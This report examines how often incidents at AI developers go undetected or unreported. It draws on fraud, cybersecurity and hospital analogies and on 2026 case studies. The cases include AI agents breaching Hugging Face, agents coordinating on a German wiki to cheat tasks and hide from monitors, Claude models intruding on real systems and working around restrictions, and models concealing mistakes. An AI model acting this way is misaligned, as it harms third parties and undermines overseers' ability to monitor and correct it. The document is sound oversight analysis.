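Meurs, Junger and colleagues applied capture-recapture to ransomware attacks on Dutch businesses between 2019 and 2023 in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, using police reports and two other sources. Ransomware suits the method because its victims usually know what has happened to them. For the same reason, the study mainly estimates how many attacks businesses notice but do not report. It leaves out intrusions that no one would ever notice, because they could not appear in any of the sources.

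The lists would be far too short for weight theft, since RAND knew of only one or two irreversible leaks of leading models. Capture-recapture looks more useful for sabotage by AI agents, which may take millions of logged actions. A developer could run two independently built monitors over the same logs and compare the confirmed cases each caught. Both monitors would probably catch clumsy sabotage more often than careful sabotage, so the developer should treat the resulting estimate as a minimum.

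### A sudden burst of scrutiny

Another approach is to find a time when people suddenly started looking much harder, and see how much more they found. This happened when Arthur Andersen collapsed. Andersen was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the United States and audited about a fifth of the country's large listed companies. After a scandal brought down its client Enron in late 2001, Andersen collapsed too, and all its clients needed new auditors. The new auditors had a strong incentive to find any fraud that Andersen had missed, as did journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Because nobody had expected the collapse, companies had no chance to clean up beforehand.

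Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had started before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose that a fraction *f* of companies in both groups had committed fraud, that a share *d* of frauds normally comes to light, and that a larger share *s* comes to light under intense scrutiny. The proportion of companies caught is then *f* × *d* among the others and *f* × *s* among the former Andersen clients. Dividing one by the other gives

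(*f* × *d*) / (*f* × *s*) = *d* / *s*.

The unknown fraud rate *f* cancels out. If intense scrutiny exposed every fraud, *s* is 1 and the ratio equals the normal detection rate.

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate of this ratio was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which implies that about two-thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected in normal times. The true undetected share is probably higher, because even very suspicious auditors miss some fraud. If they exposed only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. Enron also made people more suspicious of companies that had never used Andersen, which would make the normal detection rate look higher than it was.

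Andersen's clients do not appear to have been more dishonest than other companies to begin with. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of fraud, or of the risk of it, for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. The researchers also repeated the comparison for frauds that came to light between 2004 and 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. This second result is also some evidence that the scrutiny did not just bring forward discoveries that were coming anyway. If it had, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer frauds left to find.

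The exact figure is less certain than the general finding. It combines two measures, accounting restatements that went beyond clerical errors and frauds that auditors helped to expose. The sample contained only 21 of those frauds. The estimated detection rate ranged from 29% to 52% across the study's four measures. "Fraud" here means alleged misconduct, since the researchers could not establish intent.

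Corporate fraud is a fairly good comparison for sabotage, since intent is hard to prove in both. The comparison is discouraging because most of the fraud at large listed companies seems to have gone undetected, even though they have annual audits and investors who can make money by exposing it.

AI companies also faced a burst of scrutiny after the OpenAI case in the summer of 2026. To estimate a detection rate from the incidents that scrutiny exposed, researchers would need to know how many incidents came to light over the same period at comparable developers that had not searched for them.

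### Break-ins where the testers know the answer

Capture-recapture and the Andersen comparison require researchers to infer how many cases they cannot see. In a red-team exercise, testers break into an organisation with permission, using the methods of real attackers, and see whether its staff notice. The testers know what they did, so they do not have to infer how many of their intrusions were missed.

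In 2023 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a simulated attack on a large federal agency without warning its security team. The testers got in through a web server that the agency had failed to update and, separately, by tricking an employee into opening a malicious file. They found a list of passwords, some unchanged for more than eight years, and took control of the agency's entire Windows network. Once they had what they wanted, they started imitating less skilled attackers to see if anyone would notice. After five months the security team still had not detected them, so the testers revealed the operation. Nobody knows how much longer they could have stayed.

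The agency's security software had caught and quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the first malicious file, but staff did not always read the alerts as part of their daily routine. One afternoon, a bug caused the testers' software to send out 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic, and the monitoring tools did not flag it as unusual. A model with 8 billion parameters would be that size at one byte per parameter. A frontier model is much larger, but the incident shows that a large transfer is noticed only if someone has set up a system to detect it.

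Some of the agency's system administrators noticed something odd and investigated for weeks, but the security team never heard about it. The testers could see the administrators searching, so they moved their software elsewhere and carried on. The exercise left traces and somebody looked at a few of them, but nobody recognised the whole operation, and buying more monitoring software would not have fixed that.

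Real spies might have been harder to catch, since the testers left the system logs intact for the agency to study afterwards. On the other hand, a frontier AI developer ought to have better security than an agency with eight-year-old passwords. CISA may also be more inclined to publish exercises that went badly, because they contain more lessons. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another exercise, which the organisation itself had requested, and organisations that volunteer for testing may be more careful than those that don't.

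One exercise cannot give a detection rate, and even a fairly large set would give only a rough estimate. If security teams missed 8 of 20 simulated break-ins, the estimated miss rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. AI developers could still collect this kind of evidence on themselves, before any law requires it, by using planted tests, which are harmless imitations of incidents that measure whether staff notice.

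### Which figures apply to AI developers?

None of these figures is a detection rate for stolen weights, though some are easy to mistake for one. Mandiant's 52% is the share of discovered intrusions that the victims discovered themselves. It would probably be misread most often as the chance that a company notices an intruder, but it excludes all the intrusions that nobody discovered.

| Figure | What it measures | How it would mislead about AI developers |
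|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Median dwell time for all discovered intrusions | Much too short for weight theft, because it includes noisy crimes and omits undiscovered intrusions |
| 122 days | Median dwell time for discovered espionage and for discovered North Korean IT workers | Too short because it omits undiscovered cases; too long if AI developers monitor their staff and networks unusually well |
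| 52% | Share of discovered intrusions that victims discovered themselves | Far too high if read as a detection rate, unless nearly all intrusions come to light |
| 33% | Estimated detection rate for corporate fraud | Probably too high even for fraud; could be wrong in either direction for sabotage |
| At least 5 months | Time that testers went undetected at one federal agency | Probably too long for a developer with strong security; too short for an intruder who erases evidence |

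The 122-day median for espionage cases is the most useful of these figures for weight theft, because it describes patient intruders who want to stay hidden. If half of the discovered espionage cases lasted at least 122 days, a company that deletes its logs after 90 days will have lost the record of the break-in in at least half of such cases. It might then know that intruders had been inside but not whether they had taken the weights. Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year, but a year of logs would not have reached back to the break-in in the average BRICKSTORM case.

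It is hard to judge how much AI developers differ from Mandiant's clients. The leading developers can afford excellent security teams, but their models also attract some of the world's most capable thieves. The figures date from 2025, when Mandiant did not consider breaches to be the direct result of AI. Better AI tools since then have probably helped both attackers to hide and defenders to find them.

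We can learn almost nothing about training-data poisoning from the intrusion figures, because posting a document on a public website does not involve breaking into anything. The figures are a little more informative about sabotage by an AI agent. Like a North Korean IT worker, the agent works inside the company with access the company gave it, so defences against outsiders are not much help. A developer can record an agent's actions far more completely than an employee's, which ought to make the agent easier to catch. But the federal agency also had alerts about its intruders, which its staff did not always read.

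## How have hidden incidents at AI companies come to light?

Since 2022, several incidents at AI companies have become public after staying hidden for weeks or months. A useful record of each incident includes when it happened, who found it, when the company learned of it, and when the public or an authority heard. The time before the company learned of it shows how long nobody noticed. Any further delay before the announcement shows how long the company kept quiet.

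### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its security team noticed and stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said the attack was powered by AI, but it did not know whose AI it was.

OpenAI identified its own models as responsible for the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from the attack, so the ten days include time when OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. In OpenAI's first account, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI noticed its models behaving strangely, Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and the two security teams then got in touch. Willison (2026),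 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds from a talk OpenAI gave in August that, after investigating the strange behaviour, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. Hugging Face, which knew about the attack but not whose agents were behind it, had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. That was how OpenAI learned about the harm and that its models were responsible.

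OpenAI had seen related activity much earlier. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left each other notes. According to Willison's timeline, the agents' activity overloaded an internal server on 4 July and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, cancelled the compromised credentials and repaired the flaw, but the breach followed a week later. About 1,200 agents used a message board in the incident, and about 700 joined the attack.

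*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The failure resembles the one at the federal agency that CISA tested. Outages are also easy to misread, since servers often fail for ordinary reasons.

The victim, Hugging Face, also needed time to investigate. Tom's Hardware reports that it first asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse its attack logs, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which had no such restriction. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned only limited internal datasets and service credentials. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that the company published a detailed timeline on 27 July, with findings about customers' content, and later corrected the length of the attack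 and, on 30 July, the role of third parties. A company that reports within days will often get some facts wrong, even when it is trying to be open.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of tests in which its Claude models attempt simulated cyberattacks. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing partner, gave some of them access. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

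According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company notified Irregular and contacted the victims on 27 July, then told the public on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not detected anything. So the earliest intrusions went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three incidents in about a day and published them within a week.

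In one transcript, Claude wrote that its next action would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. In another, it determined that its target was real and stopped. A person reading either transcript would probably have noticed the problem, but nobody had read them.

There were a great many to read. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents took up only six of them, or one run in 23,501. Four of the six involved the same victim. Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but in general it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, as it acknowledged in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It did not give the size of the sample. Suppose that it was 10%, drawn at random, and that the reviewer recognised every intrusion in it. The chance of catching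 at least one of the six runs would then be

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

To find all three incidents, the sample would have to include at least one of the four runs against the first victim and both of the other two runs:

(1 − 0.9⁴) × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.3%.

Sampling works well for measuring a common fault. It is a poor way to find a rare event when a single occurrence matters.

One outside organization, a public software registry, detected part of one incident. Claude had published a malicious software package there, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's automated security removed the package after about an hour, but the registry had no reason to connect it to a test at an AI company. Anthropic did not tell the registry about the connection until after the review.

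The July search was also narrow. Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests for signs that a model had reached the internet, which it knew to look for because of OpenAI's disclosure. In August it ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models, on cybersecurity and other subjects. Among the tests that used its standard isolation software, it found none in which a model had broken out to reach outside resources. It did find that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents.

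The same August report describes a problem that more monitoring will not fix. Anthropic's automated monitors also check its models' training tasks for any that reward cheating. In some cases, the monitors correctly flagged a faulty task, but a human reviewer dismissed the warning as a false alarm, so the task stayed in use. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

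On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described further cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Usually, Claude met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

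In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had the tip all along, but they could not have known from an implausible message on a public form that an AI company's model had written it.

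Anthropic's count of incidents rose as it searched more of its records, which is some reason to doubt that the October list is complete. It is also a reason not to judge Anthropic more harshly than a company that has published no list.

### The German wiki

For roughly two months between May and July 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board, swapping advice on how to cheat on their assigned tasks and hide their behaviour from human monitors. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000, while *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports roughly 17,000, or about 280 a day.

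The wiki's moderators were the first to notice, and they began deleting the pages in June. One agent responded by posting directions to a backup page. Around half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, though anyone can choose such a name. The public heard nothing until 4 September, when the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, published a report. Its members had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which was still available.

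It is harder to establish when OpenAI knew. The researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. According to Nolan, Reuters quoted unnamed OpenAI employees who said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial doesn't cover pressure from executives. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the company knew even before the Hugging Face breach. The visits are good evidence that somebody at OpenAI had seen the wiki, but they can't show who it was, how much that person understood or whether any executive heard about it.

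OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September but did not say when it had learned of the wiki. It said it had stayed silent because it regarded the episode as similar to other cases of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) that it had already disclosed, and because the industry had no standard for such disclosures. The company wrote on X, "It is past time for us to define standards". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes more of the post.

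There is indeed no standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into any of the European Union's categories of serious incident either. OpenAI had nevertheless reported the wiki to the European Commission by 7 September, though the Commission would not say when it received the report. OpenAI's own way of classifying incidents may have contributed. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security issue. On that view, agents posting on a website that anyone may edit would hardly have looked like the same kind of problem.

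The missing standard does not fully explain OpenAI's silence, since a company can answer a direct question without one. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI in a letter whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The silence also had a practical drawback, because outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, whose review OpenAI had limited to about a week in July, published their findings before the public knew about the wiki.

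After the Nightingale report, other volunteers looked for traces of the same agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that within days they had found what appeared to be similar activity on at least 12 more websites. A chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher had close to 30 edits made between May and July. Text-sharing sites held more than 100 messages in which agents coordinated on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. A public website-statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news address.

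OpenAI did not immediately comment on these findings, and the attribution rests on the volunteers' work. The volunteers had only public pages to work from, while OpenAI presumably had records of what its agents had done. If the volunteers are right, OpenAI should have been able to find the same activity in those records with much less effort.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published its promised framework on 16 September, 11 days after confirming the wiki episode. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment under the framework, for review by the company's safety and alignment teams. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the three tracks to which reviewers can assign a case.

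| Track | Time to public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days reported |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it may delay details for security or legal reasons, or to let others fix a flaw before the public hears about it. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The company says its framework favours openness even when nobody is sure how much an incident matters.

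The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI presented it partly as a contribution to shared standards and regulation. Its deadlines are short, and a right to flag cases could help if staff see problems that their managers would prefer to keep quiet. But the wiki and Hugging Face cases both involved third parties, so they would probably have gone on the slowest track. The final appeal is to senior leadership, which would have been little use if executives pressed employees to stay silent about the wiki, as Reuters' sources said.

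The framework also depends on an employee having something to flag, so a reporting procedure can't make up for missing security controls. OpenAI told Axios that the incidents happened because its models had improved faster than it expected and because it had lacked adequate security controls to catch this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI released six reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one, models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. In others, agents looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. One upload took place in October 2025, but the framework describes the reports as covering behaviour "observed in the last six months", which would mean since mid-March 2026. If both statements are exact, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that upload, though it may have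 been using "six months" loosely.

OpenAI published only six incidents, while California's complaint cites more than 80 losses of control. The two figures may cover different things, and many of the 80 may have been trivial. Without an account of each one, nobody outside the company and the state can tell how OpenAI chose which to publish.

### Theft by an insider and a quiet break-in

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres to a personal account. According to the US Justice Department's 2024 indictment, he copied more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023. Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when it detected Ding uploading more files. Ding said the files were only a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted them.

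Later that month, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company. It then searched the history of his network activity and found the earlier copying. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) searched his home in January 2024, and the public learned of the case when prosecutors unsealed the indictment in March. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

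Google still had its records more than 18 months after the first copying, which was fortunate because companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. The case also shows how an innocent explanation can end an inquiry. Google had identified the right employee and a suspicious upload, but it looked further back only after receiving news from outside the company.

In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the break-in in July 2024, citing people familiar with it.

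That reasoning may have been correct, but it left OpenAI as the only judge of who the intruder was, and an intruder working for a foreign government would have good reason to look like a private individual. The FBI might have had information that could check OpenAI's conclusion. The main problem here was disclosure rather than detection, since the public learned of the intrusion about 15 months after OpenAI's staff and board did.

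### Propaganda in plain view

The Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites dates from 2022. French government analysts exposed it in February 2024, and NewsGuard published its tests of chatbots more than a year later, in March 2025.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows when the companies first noticed the network's articles in their training data, or whether they noticed before NewsGuard's audit. The network had to publish its articles openly to influence readers and chatbots. But outsiders could not see which articles a developer had collected or how much those articles had changed a model, so NewsGuard could test for the result only by asking the chatbots questions.

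### How the cases compare

| Case | When it happened | Who found it | When the company knew | When the public or an authority heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | Weekend of 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face; OpenAI found its agents' part in it | By 21 July; it had seen related activity in late May | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Three intrusions by Claude | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in a special search | 23–24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026; victims from 27 July |
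| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 2026 | Anthropic | Exact date not public | Police after about two months; public in October 2026 |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | May to July 2026 | Moderators saw the posts; outside researchers traced them | OpenAI has not said; staff reportedly knew for weeks | 4 September 2026; European Commission by 7 September |
| Theft of Google's AI secrets | May 2022 to May 2023 | Google, after a later upload and outside news | December 2023 | FBI by January 2024; public in March 2024 |
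| Break-in at OpenAI | Early 2023 | OpenAI | By April 2023 | July 2024, from the press |
| Pravda network | From 2022 | French analysts, journalists and NewsGuard | Not public | February 2024 for the network; March 2025 for its effect on chatbots |

Several of these cases came to light only because somebody had a reason to search evidence that already existed, not because of new detection technology. Anthropic's three intrusions would probably still be unnoticed in its transcripts if OpenAI had not announced the Hugging Face breach. Nightingale's researchers had to reconstruct the wiki pages, and Google found Ding's earlier copying by searching old records.

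None of the incidents was well hidden. The agents on the wiki posted in public by the thousand, Claude wrote out its reasoning, and Ding used an account in his own name, though he took some care to evade Google's automated checks. If incidents this visible could go unnoticed or unannounced for months, better-hidden ones would probably take longer to come to light.

We can't infer from these cases how many better-hidden incidents there are. Suppose that AI companies have had ten, and that each has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none has become public is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If we initially thought that ten such incidents and none were equally likely, then after seeing none we should still put the chance of ten at 0.6/(0.6 + 1), or about 37%. The absence of a well-hidden case from the table is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none.

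The table doesn't prove that there is a large hidden total, either. Most of the 2026 cases arose in tests or training, often with some safeguards switched off, and the companies' ordinary products may behave much better. Anthropic's review does give a rate, six bad runs in 141,006, but only for one company's cybersecurity tests. A company that searched its records thoroughly and found nothing would have had little reason to announce it, so searches that found incidents are probably overrepresented.

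The table includes no theft of a trained model and no confirmed sabotage, two of the harms that most concern lawmakers. Ding stole designs and software, and the intruder at OpenAI never reached the models. The closest case to sabotage involves the models that tried to conceal their mistakes from OpenAI, which could report only the attempts that failed.

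## How much goes unreported even when people know of it?

To measure underreporting, the failure to report an event that somebody noticed, researchers need a list of events that doesn't depend on the reports. Nobody has such a list for AI companies. Hospitals have something close to one, because doctors and nurses write down what happens to each patient whether or not they think anything has gone wrong. Investigators can compare those records with the incident reports.

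### Harm in hospitals

The inspector general of the US health department has made this comparison twice. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the records for signs of harm, then doctors examined 420 cases more closely and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspector general asked the hospitals whether staff had entered each event in an incident reporting system. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which staff had reported 40, or 14%.

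All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, but staff did not report most cases of harm, including 16 of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability.

Hospital administrators then explained why staff had not reported events. In 62% of all the events, they thought staff had not seen anything they needed to report, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would do it. These explanations are secondhand and came about two years after the events. An administrator would probably also be reluctant to tell a government inspector that a colleague had hidden something, so the figures may miss some cases where staff deliberately kept quiet.

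Reporting depended heavily on the kind of event. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related harms, such as infections. A fall is sudden and easy to see, while an infection develops over days, and staff who see many infections can come to regard them as routine. Some administrators worried that this difference in reporting skewed their safety work towards falls and away from slower harms such as blood clots.

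For the second comparison, reviewers examined the records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. They found 299 harm events, and 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 49% of the 266 were not in any incident reporting or surveillance system, and it was unclear whether another 16% were. Hospitals had definitely captured the other 94 events (35%).

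The drop from 86% missed to 49% probably overstates the improvement. If hospitals had also missed the unclear cases, the second figure would be 65%. The second review also seems to have counted more kinds of system. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* explains that hospitals most often found harms by having someone read medical records, which is quite different from a nurse deciding to file a report.

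The reasons had changed little. Staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm. In 20%, they could not distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying disease. In 16%, the hospital did not normally record that kind of event. Hospitals said their systems should have caught only 8%. The HHS inspector general's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

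Hospitals have some reason to dispute those definitions. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects that most of the supposed harms are well-known side effects of proper treatment. In one case, a stroke patient who could not swallow was fed through a tube, inhaled some of the food and developed pneumonia. If such cases don't belong in the count, hospitals miss fewer real incidents than the reviews suggest. The objection is weaker for deaths and permanent injuries, which a hospital would want to study even if nobody was at fault.

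### What happens when the law requires a report?

Hospitals must also report some events to outside authorities. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required reports of certain harms, usually the most serious. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, required reports of certain infections. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined what hospitals did with the 94 captured events. Hospitals were required to report 15 of them and had reported 5.

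Hospitals knew about all 15 events, so their failures to report are underreporting in the strict sense. They reported 4 of the 9 infections that CMS required them to report and 1 of the 8 events that states required them to report (two events fell under both rules). Two of the events they failed to report to states had contributed to patients' deaths.

The inspector general asked about the missing infection reports and found that some hospitals wrongly believed the infections did not meet the reporting criteria. One had decided that a patient already had an infection on arrival, although it developed more than three days after admission. Others could not tell whether they had sent a report. The inspector general counted "don't know" as a failure to report, so the true reporting rate may be slightly higher.

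The duty to report seems to have had some effect. Hospitals reported a third of the 15 captured events that the rules covered, and voluntarily reported 7 of the 79 (9%) that the rules did not cover. But rules tend to cover more serious events, which hospitals might have reported more often anyway. Fifteen events is also a very small sample. If they were a simple random sample, the true reporting rate for covered events could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%.

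The figure of a third overstates how much the authorities learned, because it leaves out the events that hospitals never captured. If the rules covered the same proportion of the other 172 events, hospitals should have reported about 42 events in all, and the 5 they did report would be only 12% of the total. An earlier follow-up to the 2008 sample similarly found that hospitals had reported only 3 of the 35 events that state rules required them to report. In most of the 35 cases, the hospital had not identified the event.

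CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting in healthcare has missed incidents, and that AI needs mandatory, voluntary and public reporting together. The hospital figures support using several channels. They also suggest that a mandate alone will leave large gaps if the people it covers don't recognise what they must report.

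### Side effects of medicines

Doctors report even fewer of the side effects of medicines. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study counted side effects by an independent method, such as following patients closely, and compared the count with the number of reports. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

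Doctors in general practice failed to report a median of 80% of serious reactions, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%.

These percentages combine two failures. Sometimes a doctor suspects the drug but doesn't file a report. Other times the doctor never suspects it, since a rash that develops after a patient takes a new pill may look like any other rash, and so has nothing to report. The review can't show how much each failure contributed.

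### Victims who keep quiet

Ransomware victims usually know they have been attacked because the attacker tells them. In July 2022, the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang with more than 1,500 victims around the world, and watched its operations for about seven months. This let the FBI compare the gang's records with the reports that police had received. Its director, Christopher Wray, announced in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the problem to law enforcement.

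Most of the other 80% knew they were victims and did not tell the police. Some may have told an insurer or a regulator, and one gang's victims may not be typical. Still, investigators rarely have a victim list written by the criminals themselves, and it is hard to think of a better denominator for a reporting rate.

Companies also seem to choose which attacks to reveal. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that listed American companies had disclosed with attacks they had withheld until outsiders found out. The companies' shares fell by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack was discovered, but by only 0.7% in the month an attack was disclosed. Amir and colleagues conclude that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. They estimate that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about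 a 40% chance one has happened.

Investors dislike learning that managers hid something, which might explain part of the larger fall. The study also can't include attacks that remain secret. But if its conclusion is right, companies' disclosures make attacks look milder than they are, because the most damaging ones are the most likely to be missing.

### Does immunity or confidentiality help?

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that persuades people to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the workers. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a licence suspension,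 unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

The system has received roughly 100,000 reports a year recently, which shows that many people will report when they have some protection. Some pilots report mainly to protect themselves in case the FAA has noticed a violation. But nobody knows how many errors and near misses occur, so 100,000 could be most of them or a small fraction. The total also doesn't show how many people would have reported without immunity.

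Reporting rates can be very high without compulsion. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study by Dolbeer, which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, even though reporting them is mainly voluntary.

A bird strike is easy to recognise, though, and hardly anyone blames the pilot. The FAA also collects reports from many people who might have noticed a strike. Most reports in its database came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including flight attendants and technicians.

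The wildlife figure is good evidence for having several channels and for reporting events that carry little blame. But pilots don't need immunity to report hitting a goose, so the figure is poor evidence that immunity would persuade a company to reveal something embarrassing.

Confidentiality can also make its own effects hard to measure. American hospitals can share safety information with patient safety organisations, and a 2005 law protects what they share. The inspector general therefore left those reports out of its count of voluntary reports. Hospitals may have shared many more events in confidence than the 7 it found, but the figures don't show how many.

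| Field | Events counted | Share unreported | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' own systems, 2008 | 293 harms found in patient records | 86% | Staff did not recognise the event as reportable |
| Hospitals' own systems, 2018 | 266 harms found in patient records | 49%, or 65% with unclear cases | Staff did not regard the event as harm |
| Hospitals' legal duties, 2018 | 15 captured events that the rules covered | 67% | Hospitals misread the criteria or kept poor records |
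| Medicines | Side effects in 37 studies | 94% in the median study | Doctors did not suspect the drug, or suspected it and did not report; shares unknown |
| Hive ransomware | The gang's victims | About 80% | Victims chose not to tell the police |
| Wildlife strikes | Collisions with commercial aircraft | About 9% | Not established |

People repeatedly fail to recognise an event, even when they are trained professionals who work with the affected patient every day. Deliberate silence becomes a more important reason for non-reporting when victims know exactly what happened and expect to lose by revealing it. An AI developer could easily have both problems. An engineer may mistake sabotage for a bug, and an executive who learns that model weights were stolen may stay silent out of worry about the share price.

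### Reports of AI incidents

California has required incident reports from frontier developers since January 2026, but there is no public count of those it has received. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the emergency office's page on SB 53, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report in confidence, but it doesn't give a total. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual report on critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders will find it difficult to check the number, because the law exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act (text reproduced by the law firm Sidley). CalMatters (2025) observed that the law's transparency measures stop short of full public visibility.

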